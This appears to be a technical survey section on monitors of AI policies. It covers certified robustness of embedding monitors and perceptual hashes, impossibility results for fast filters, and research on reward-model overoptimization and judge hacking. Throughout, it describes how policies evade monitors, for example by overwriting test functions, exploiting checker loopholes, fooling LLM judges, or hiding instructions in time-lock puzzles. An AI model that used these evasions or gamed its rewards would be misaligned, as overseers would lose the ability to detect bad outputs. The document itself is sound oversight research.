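A monitor with only two verdicts has p_B = 1 − p_A, so the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if 90% of noisy copies get the same verdict and 0.58 if 99% do.

The smoothing certificate is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Brau and colleagues explain that, after smoothing, Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the original network is. The majority changes only when p_A falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero, so the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A). Dividing the margin by 1/σ gives the radius.

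The monitor can only estimate p_A from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same verdict, the radius is 0.95 at the same confidence, but running a small monitor that many times would remove its price advantage. By Belenky and colleagues' rough estimates, 100,000 runs of their encoder would cost about ten cents, ten times as much as one verdict from an LLM judge.

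*Center Smoothing* (2021) extends the method to networks that output vectors. The smoothed embedding of x is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the embeddings of its noisy copies. Suppose that for every x′ within ε of x, the ball of radius R around this centre contains more than half of the embeddings of x′'s noisy copies. The smallest ball for x′ then has a radius of at most R and contains at least half of the same embeddings. The two balls must share an embedding, so their centres are at most 2R apart. If the monitor's margin is more than 2R, no change smaller than ε can alter the verdict.

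The proof uses the triangle inequality, which does not hold for many perceptual metrics, including cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v). Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *LipSim* that approximating the inequality for such metrics makes the bound very loose. A monitor that uses Euclidean distance between embeddings avoids this problem, but it still has to process many noisy copies of each output.

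### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a three-layer network whose layers multiply their inputs by 2, 3 and 4 in turn, with a ReLU after each of the first two. Suppose an attacker can choose any input from −1 to 2.

1. Multiplying by 2 gives a range of −2 to 4.
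2. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 4.
3. Multiplying by 3 gives 0 to 12, which ReLU leaves unchanged.
4. Multiplying by 4 gives a final range of 0 to 48.

No input in the allowed range can produce an output outside the final range. For a hash with many components, the verifier finds how far each component can move at most from its original value and adds up these distances. If the total is within the matching threshold, no allowed change can evade the hash.

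The ranges are often much wider than necessary because the method treats each quantity as independent. Suppose two neurons both copy an input between −1 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives −3 to 3. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Methods that track linear relations between the quantities give tighter bounds but require more computation. Developers can also train the network to keep its ranges narrow.

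### LipSim

Ghazanfari and colleagues first tested DreamSim, which was the leading learned metric for image similarity at the time and combines embeddings from three vision transformers. Each test example contains a reference picture, two variations, and people's judgments of which variation is more similar to the reference. The attacker could change only the reference picture. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people.

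| L2 size of the change | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of size 2 averages little more than one brightness level out of 255. A change that small was enough to make DreamSim's judgments differ from people's almost every time.

LipSim uses a convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained it to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on human judgments with a loss that rewards large margins. A final step places each embedding on the unit sphere. The difference between the distances from a reference x to the variations x₀ and x₁ is then f(x) · (f(x₁) − f(x₀)). Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most δ, so the difference changes by at most δ · ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The certified radius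 is therefore M / ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖, where M is the margin.

A version that scored 85.6% in the table was certifiably correct on 62.9% of the test cases at a radius of 0.14, 35.4% at 0.28 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training for larger margins lowered the ordinary score to 82.9% but raised the certified scores at the same radii to 66.4%, 44.9% and 23.5%.

LipSim's certified scores are far below its scores under attack. The proof covered 11.2% of cases at a radius of 0.42, yet an attack of size 0.5 left 82.9% correct. LipSim's true robustness lies between the two, since the proof may underestimate it and a better attack may exist.

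### CertPHash

CertPHash was the first perceptual hash with certificates against both evasion and collision. Yang and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate existing hashes such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, with three terms in the loss:

L = L_evasion + λ · L_collision + μ · L_func

L_evasion is an upper bound on how far any allowed change can move a picture's hash from its target value. L_collision penalizes cases where the verifier cannot rule out that allowed changes bring the hashes of two different pictures within the matching threshold. L_func keeps the ranges narrow and the neurons in balance early in training, while the size of the allowed change grows from zero to its target. After that, μ is zero.

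The evasion check works forward from a picture, bounding every hash that an allowed change could produce and testing whether all of them still match the original. The collision check works backward from the hash. For each picture, it computes a region containing every input whose hash would match, then tests whether two pictures' regions overlap. This takes much more computation, so Yang and colleagues ran it only on a small network for MNIST digits, and only for inputs within 96/255 of each original.

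The training allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Researchers call this cap on the largest single change an ℓ∞ limit.

| Training | Certified no-evasion, photographs | Certified no-collision, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 0% |
| CertPHash | 100% | 95% |

These two results come from different networks, one imitating PhotoDNA and the other PDQ. The network for digits also had a certified no-evasion rate of 99.9%. A score near zero for adversarial training means the verifier could prove almost nothing, so it does not show that attacks would almost always succeed.

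The collision certificate rules out a picture that matches two different references at once. Alone, it doesn't rule out altering a picture until it matches another reference instead of its own. Within the region the verifier searched, the two certificates together rule this out for changes up to 8/255, because the altered picture must still match its own reference. Yang and colleagues attacked the digit hash with a larger limit of about 13/255 and produced collisions 21% of the time.

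In the researchers' own tests, certification reduced usefulness only slightly. A version trained for changes of 1/255 recognized copies after 16 kinds of ordinary edit with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ. Training on photographs took about five times as long as ordinary training, but slightly less time than adversarial training.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash* (2026), reached a less favourable conclusion about the version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ. It became noticeably worse than the original PDQ at recognizing copies as brightness and contrast increased. Its bits also carried less information. A bit that is equally often 0 and 1 has an entropy of 1, and PDQ's bits averaged 1.00. CertPHash's bits averaged 0.50 when it was trained for changes of 2/255 and 0.43 when it was trained for 8/255. With 256 bits, an average of 0.43 means the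 hash has at most 110 effective bits, and probably fewer, since the bits may depend on one another.

In black-box attacks with the same L2 limit, Jiang and colleagues flipped about as many bits in CertPHash as in ordinary PDQ. This is consistent with the certificate, because an attack with an L2 limit can change a few pixels by much more than 8/255, and the certificate permits many flipped bits as long as the hash still matches. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival design, which spreads a picture's information more evenly across the bits but has no certificate yet.

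The matching threshold may be a bigger problem, because a hash that matches everything gets a perfect certified no-evasion rate. Yang and colleagues count two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in up to 90 of 256 bits. Jain and colleagues estimated that ordinary PDQ would wrongly flag 36% of images at that setting. C-PDQ, which matched every unrelated pair in Sun and colleagues' tests, appears to be a version of CertPHash.

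### Certificates for text

Most text encoders are transformers, which are hard to certify. Their attention layers multiply the input vectors by one another, so the layers' sensitivity grows without limit as the vectors get longer. The layers therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements for them, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

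*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much enforcing a small Lipschitz bound can reduce accuracy. A 145-million-parameter language model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching a standard model's 39.4% required a bound of 10^264. With a bound that large, the certified radius is practically zero for any realistic margin.

Text also needs a different measure of change, since a writer cannot alter a word by 0.01. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses edit distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the method divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so that one edit can change a class score by at most 1. The margin then gives the number of edits that cannot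 change the verdict. The method works for convolutional classifiers. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, with a radius that counts replaced words.

Measuring a certified radius in edits creates a problem that better training cannot solve. In Frias's audit, changing one word reversed a clinical instruction. If one version is acceptable and the other is not, a correct monitor must give them different verdicts, so neither can have a certified radius of even one word. Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict between invariance and sensitivity in images, but in text a single edit can cause it.

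Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, avoids the problem by certifying a list of paraphrases instead of a radius. The operator declares a finite set of rewrites that should not change the verdict, embeds them all, and records R, the largest distance between a rewrite's embedding and the original's. If every embedding has length one, no listed rewrite can change the text's cosine similarity with a reference by more than R. A verdict with a margin above R therefore holds for the whole list.

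Koomullil also tested whether encoders separate paraphrases from edits that change meaning. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions, and three other language models checked them. With one encoder, all the meaning-changing edits moved the embedding farther than any paraphrase did for only 30% of the questions. With another encoder, this was true for 20%. For 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each, the figures were 100% and 98%.

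The result for paragraphs is surprising, because one altered detail should matter less in a longer text. The typical gap was also large, which implies that even the mildest meaning-changing edit lowered the cosine to about 0.8 or less, whereas the reversals in Frias's audit left it at 0.83 or higher. The edits to paragraphs may have altered more of the text than a careful attacker would.

### Why small changes do not bound a policy

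The main argument against relying on certificates to control a policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate covers only outputs within a certain distance of a given output.
2. That distance is small compared with the differences among outputs that could do the same task.
3. A policy in training can produce any of those outputs and need not stay close to a stored example.
4. Therefore, a policy can find bad outputs that the monitor misses without making any change that a certificate rules out.

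Premise 1 is true by definition. The evidence for premise 2 is strong, at least for text. A 200-token text has 50 trillion variants that differ from it in two tokens, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^940 texts of that length. Most texts of that length are gibberish, but many faithful paraphrases also differ from the original by far more than a few edits. A clear example for premise 3 is the translation model that Yan and colleagues trained, which ended up praising a hotel.

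A Lipschitz network provides a certificate for every output a policy can produce, including new ones. But if the monitor misses a new kind of bad output, the certificate only guarantees that the monitor also misses close variants.

Certificates might still help by ruling out the smallest changes that get past a monitor, forcing a policy to make larger ones. Yang and colleagues tested something like this for a human attacker. They gave attackers the gradients and let them make changes beyond the certified size, up to a limit at which nearly all attacks on an ordinarily trained hash succeeded.

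| Attack | Typical largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CertPHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, photographs | 9/255 | 89% | 69% | 1% |
| Collision, photographs | 26/255 | 90% | 22% | 19% |
| Evasion, digits | 27/255 | 99% | 20% | 0% |
| Collision, digits | 13/255 | 100% | 57% | 21% |

Certified training clearly helped beyond the certified radius, especially against evasion, but it did little better than adversarial training against collisions between photographs. Sun and colleagues still evaded both hashes trained for provable robustness more than 94% of the time when they had white-box access and used a wider range of changes.

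The smallest edit is often not the one that takes a policy the fewest nats. Adopting a familiar writing style changes every sentence but takes far fewer nats than producing a short, improbable string of tokens. Certificates limit the size of an edit, whereas training favours outputs that the policy already produces fairly often.

The benefit to a developer therefore depends on the share of the monitor's misses that are close to known bad examples. In the earlier example, the first unflagged bad output appeared after an average of 2,000 samples. If a tenth of all misses are within the certified radius of a stored example, and certified training removes all of these, the average wait rises to 2,222 samples and the minimum distance to a policy that produces only unflagged bad outputs rises by 0.11 nats. If the share is nine tenths, the wait rises to 20,000 samples and the distance rises by 2.3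 nats. The share is probably small for long texts and larger for tasks with short, standardized outputs.

Another possible benefit is a smoother training signal. A monitor with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have sudden jumps in score like the one a single token caused in Belenky and colleagues' probe, which should make it harder for a policy to exploit an isolated abnormal score. But outputs similar to a missed one also get nearly the same score, so a policy that finds one miss will receive similar rewards for many variations on it. This makes the monitor's errors more systematic and so easier to learn. None of these studies trained a policy against a certified monitor, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

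### What a sufficient certificate would have to cover

A certificate that bounded a policy would have to cover every bad output the policy could produce, however different from the stored examples. A weaker certificate could allow some exceptions, for instance by guaranteeing that no policy within 5 nats of the starting one produces unflagged bad outputs more than half the time.

By the formula for the minimum distance, this weaker guarantee requires that unflagged bad outputs make up less than about one in 88,000 of the starting policy's outputs. A developer could establish this with 95% confidence by drawing about 264,000 outputs and finding no unflagged bad ones among them. This requires no proof about the encoder, but someone has to label every unflagged output in the sample correctly. The guarantee no longer holds once the policy has moved more than 5 nats, which it can do through harmless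 changes in style.

To prove the stronger version, a developer would need a formal definition of a bad output that applies to any text the policy might write. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the monitor runs, and that no current method comes close to this. Koomullil similarly rules out proofs about real-world correctness because they would require a formal description of the world. He uses explicit lists of paraphrases instead, but a policy can write a paraphrase that is not listed.

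In narrow cases, developers can define the set exactly. Wong and colleagues could label every hack in their coding environment because each one had to overwrite the function that runs the tests. But a developer who knows the loophole that precisely can check for it directly or remove it, and does not need a similarity monitor.

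## Monitor size and security

A similarity monitor's size can mean the length of its hash or embedding, its encoder's parameter count, or the computing time it spends on each output relative to the policy. Nominal hash length proved a poor predictor of collisions, and the number of measurements limits how many adaptive queries a linear sketch can withstand. Parameter count and computing time raise a different problem, because developers often want a monitor far smaller than the policy it checks. Belenky and colleagues' encoder, for example, has 14 million parameters and scores the work of leading language models.

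### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that check prompts before a language model reads them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The developer does not trust the model, and some prompts make it produce harmful outputs.
2. A simple program can generate innocent prompts, and these are varied enough to contain a lot of randomness.
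3. The filter runs much faster than the model. Its designers may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's weights, and it has to let innocent prompts through.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

It follows that, for some modified version of the model, there is a source of harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can reliably tell from innocent ones. The modified model behaves like the original on almost all innocent prompts.

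A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation that extra processors cannot speed up. The classic version, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a starting number r, and asks for the result of squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The sender can use the primes to take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, someone who knows only n has to do the squarings one after another.

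With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With very large primes, the sender can make the solver's work take as long as they like, and the shortcut still takes only a moment.

The proof uses a prompt that hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle. Only a program with enough time to solve the puzzle can tell this prompt from an innocent one, and the filter, unlike the modified model, doesn't have enough time.

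The theorem doesn't specify how much faster than the model the filter must be. If the model can take about t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If t is one trillion, that limit is a million steps when ε is 0.5 and 63 billion when ε is 0.9. So the theorem may or may not apply to a monitor that uses a thousandth of the policy's compute.

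A second theorem covers filters that also read the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, Ball and colleagues construct a modified model and a measure of harm. The modified model's outputs are harmful by this measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. Computing the measure requires solving a puzzle hidden in the output, which would take any efficient filter far too long, and neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure.

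### What this means for a small encoder

Ball and colleagues accept that these models may be contrived. No developer would build a model that looks for puzzles in its prompts, and the harmful prompts must be specially constructed. The theorems show only that such models exist, not that they are common. But Ball and colleagues argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a digital currency platform, through a flaw that had seemed to be a theoretical curiosity.

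This precedent is a good reason for caution when someone else built the model and may have hidden something in it. It is less relevant to a policy that a developer trains with ordinary reinforcement learning. Such a policy would have to write outputs that hide a puzzle, and the hidden content would have to earn reward. The policy has practically no chance of sampling such an output by accident, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

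The second theorem depends heavily on its measure of harm, which involves solving a puzzle inside the text. People do not normally judge texts this way. Ball and colleagues give a more realistic example, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A small encoder would probably miss this recommendation, and a large judge might too, though the theorem does not show that it must.

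Premise 3 is also less well supported for monitors than for filters in general. Ball and colleagues defend it by arguing that if a filter were as powerful as the model, developers could use the filter in its place. But a monitor can be as large as the policy and still be unable to replace it, because its developers trained it only to classify.

A monitor does not always need as much computing time as the policy, because checking an output can be far easier than producing it. For example, a simple text search could find the overwritten test functions in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, however large the policy was. Other bad outputs, such as a program with a subtle error, take many steps of reasoning to recognize. An encoder with a few layers does a small, fixed amount of work per token, so it may be unable to recognize these outputs however much training data it gets. Ball and colleagues'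 theorems cover an extreme case of this problem.

### The law of robustness

A theorem about the number of parameters suggests that small networks cannot be both accurate and smooth. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider a network with p parameters that learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers and a noisy label. If the network fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then its Lipschitz constant L, the most it can stretch any distance, is at least about

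√(nd/p)

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how closely it fits. A network with n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit needs about nd.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single smooth function fits the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, such a function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property related to isoperimetry, so it is very unlikely to match a mixture of different labels. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

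Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real data in a calculation they call highly speculative. They replace d with a much smaller effective dimension because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For ImageNet's 14 million pictures, they estimate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Hu and colleagues' certified networks, with one and two billion parameters, were still improving with size, which is consistent with the estimate but does little to confirm it.

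Under the law, size is necessary for a smooth fit, but the law does not show that it is sufficient. Belenky and colleagues' encoder has about 2,000 parameters for each of the 7,114 trajectories in its dataset. If the law applied to text in the same way, it would allow a smooth fit as long as the data had fewer than about 2,000 effective dimensions. Yet changing one token made the probe's score jump. Ordinary training does not optimize for smoothness, so a network that is large enough for a smooth fit may still not learn one.

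Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large monitor and then a small one to imitate it improves the law's trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. The law's conclusion may not hold if training stops before the network fits the noise in its labels, so a small monitor that makes some errors on its training data might still be smooth.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, extended the law to any data within a bounded region. They found a second lower bound on L, of order n^(1/d), that holds however many parameters the model has. This bound matters only when there are extremely many examples for the number of dimensions. For 14 million examples in 40 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.5.

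A smooth network can also be wrong about new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a sufficiently smooth network fits its training labels more closely than the noise allows, its worst-case error under small changes is higher on new inputs than on the training examples. The law therefore provides little information about a policy, which can write outputs unlike anything in the monitor's training data.

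### Reward-model size under optimization

Experiments with reward models give more direct evidence. A reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a score, so it resembles an encoder with a probe. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of responses labelled with the large model's preferences. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true reward.

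The true reward first rose and then fell. With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient β, which describes how strongly optimization eventually backfires, fell smoothly as the reward models grew. α also changed with size for best-of-n selection, but it could be held constant for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10.

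Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of the true reward. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = α/(2β), so halving β while holding α constant doubles d and quadruples the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats. (These values are illustrative.) A modest gain in the reward model's robustness could therefore allow much more training.

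The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. They warn that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. If small encoders do the same, the patterns a policy can exploit will often be simple ones that it already produces.

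### The amount of training data

A reward model's training data limits how far a policy can usefully optimize against it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that M comparisons between pairs of responses can support an improvement in true reward of at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and K is the KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 13.3, so moving the policy more than 13.3 nats cannot raise this ceiling. The ceiling is lower if many of the compared responses are irrelevant to the prompt at hand.

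The ceiling rises very slowly with more data, increasing by 37% as the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. A constant plus a term proportional to √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak true reward. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the results support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

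The proof assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other. Real encoders generalize between similar responses, so the ceiling is not a strict limit for them. The experiments also selected among existing responses and did not train a policy.

### Judges of different sizes

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems with a frozen LLM judge as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that initially solved 33% of the test problems. "Fooled" is the increase in the judge's miss rate as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0% means no change and 100% means that the judge accepted every wrong answer.

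| Judge, with parameters | AUC before training | Outputs until 30% fooled | Fooled after 101–150 steps | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 830 | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 1,100 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 1,200 | 83% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 1,500 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 900 | 98% | 9% |
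| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 1,100 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 3,200 | 37% | 33% |

Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less. Size was a poor predictor between families, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The AUC before training predicted the final level better, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairs of judge and policy. With so few pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that accuracy on stored outputs did not predict which judge would work best, but their two judges had nearly equal accuracy, while Wang's differed widely.

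Wang also tested whether the judge's size relative to the policy matters. A 3-billion-parameter judge with a 0.5-billion policy reached the 30% level 2.6 times sooner than a 7-billion judge with a 1.5-billion policy, and after 5 to 7 nats instead of 14 to 16, even though the first judge was six times the size of its policy and the second about five times. The judge's own quality seems to have mattered more than its size relative to the policy, although the 12 pairs were too few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one pair had a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about an encoder monitoring a policy thousands of times its size.

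Wang, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) also found that the size of the reward model mattered most, in creative writing with models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when models checked mathematics, policies still exploited the more accurate ones, especially those fine-tuned for the task. Most embedding monitors are specially trained too, so a high AUC may be less reassuring for them than for Wang's off-the-shelf judges.

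Giving a monitor more computing time per output has a less consistent effect than giving it more parameters. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a study in which reward models that reasoned before scoring outperformed those that did not on validation data, but lost much of this advantage during policy optimization and often ended up performing worse.

### Detection and attacks without a trained policy

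Larger monitors also catch more hacks by policies that did not train against them, but the gains can level off quickly. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained eight models to exploit a loophole in mathematics problems, then asked language models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to detect the exploitation from the written reasoning. Detection improved with monitor size in every case, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger policies were harder to catch because their reasoning was more convincing.

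In one of the loopholes, the checker accepted any negative number as correct, and policies learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. To a monitor without information about this flaw, the output looks like an ordinary solution with a slip at the end. Increasing the monitor's size stops helping because more parameters do not supply that information. The researchers got better results by cutting off the policy's reasoning at several points and measuring how early its answer would already earn the reward. In one experiment, this method reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter monitor. It needs no separate monitor but requires many extra samples from the policy.

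Results from deliberate attacks on classifiers are similarly mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into text classifiers and attacked them by adding short strings of tokens. On film reviews, a white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. The smallest model was already 98% accurate on unaltered spam messages, so accuracy on unaltered text was a poor guide to how easily a model could be attacked.

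Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to slightly earlier. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning. At every size, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by increasing its computation more slowly than the defender, though this advantage shrank as the models grew.

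*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested attacks that try to make chat models comply with harmful requests, and found that the benefit of size depends on the kind of attack. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but hardly any against one that needs little. A policy that changes its style is more like the second kind of attack, since it uses no gradients and only needs phrasings it already produces. But Wang's larger judges did resist policies better, even though those policies used only fluent wrong solutions, so size may help more against policies than this comparison suggests.

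### Choosing between small and large monitors

The main argument for a small monitor is that it can check every output. At Belenky and colleagues' rough prices, scoring the 102,400 outputs of one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs would cost about $1,000 with an LLM judge and ten cents with the encoder. That saving is small compared with the cost of training a large model, but it matters more in deployment, where a system may produce millions of outputs a day.

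A developer could also run a large judge on a random sample of outputs. The policy cannot learn which outputs the judge will check, so the misses due to sampling are random, and random errors did less harm than systematic ones in training. But sampling weakens the penalty. If a judge that catches 67% of hacks checks one output in five, a 3-point penalty lowers a hack's average reward by 0.4 points instead of 2. The developer could make the penalty five times larger to compensate, but very large penalties sometimes led Wong and colleagues' policies to stop attempting the task.

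A small monitor is also cheap to refit on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the value of refitting by assuming that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. With k rounds of equal length, the true reward is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With k rounds of refitting, the peak would move to k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence, so four rounds would allow sixteen times as many nats. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. But if it holds even roughly, frequent refitting could make up for a large difference in monitor size.

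Labels may limit refitting more than computation does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, no reward model of any size did much better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, larger models generally improved faster with more data. Together with Howe and colleagues' results, this suggests that a larger monitor makes better use of scarce labels but worse use of scarce computation.

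A large judge could supply the labels for a small monitor. Judging a random 2% of the outputs in a 102,400-output run would cost about $20 and give about 2,000 labels, all on the policy's current behaviour. The small monitor could then score every output and be refitted on these labels to catch hacks it had missed. Refitting would not help with hacks that the judge also missed, and these would become more common if the policy found them, because refitting would remove the other hacks first.
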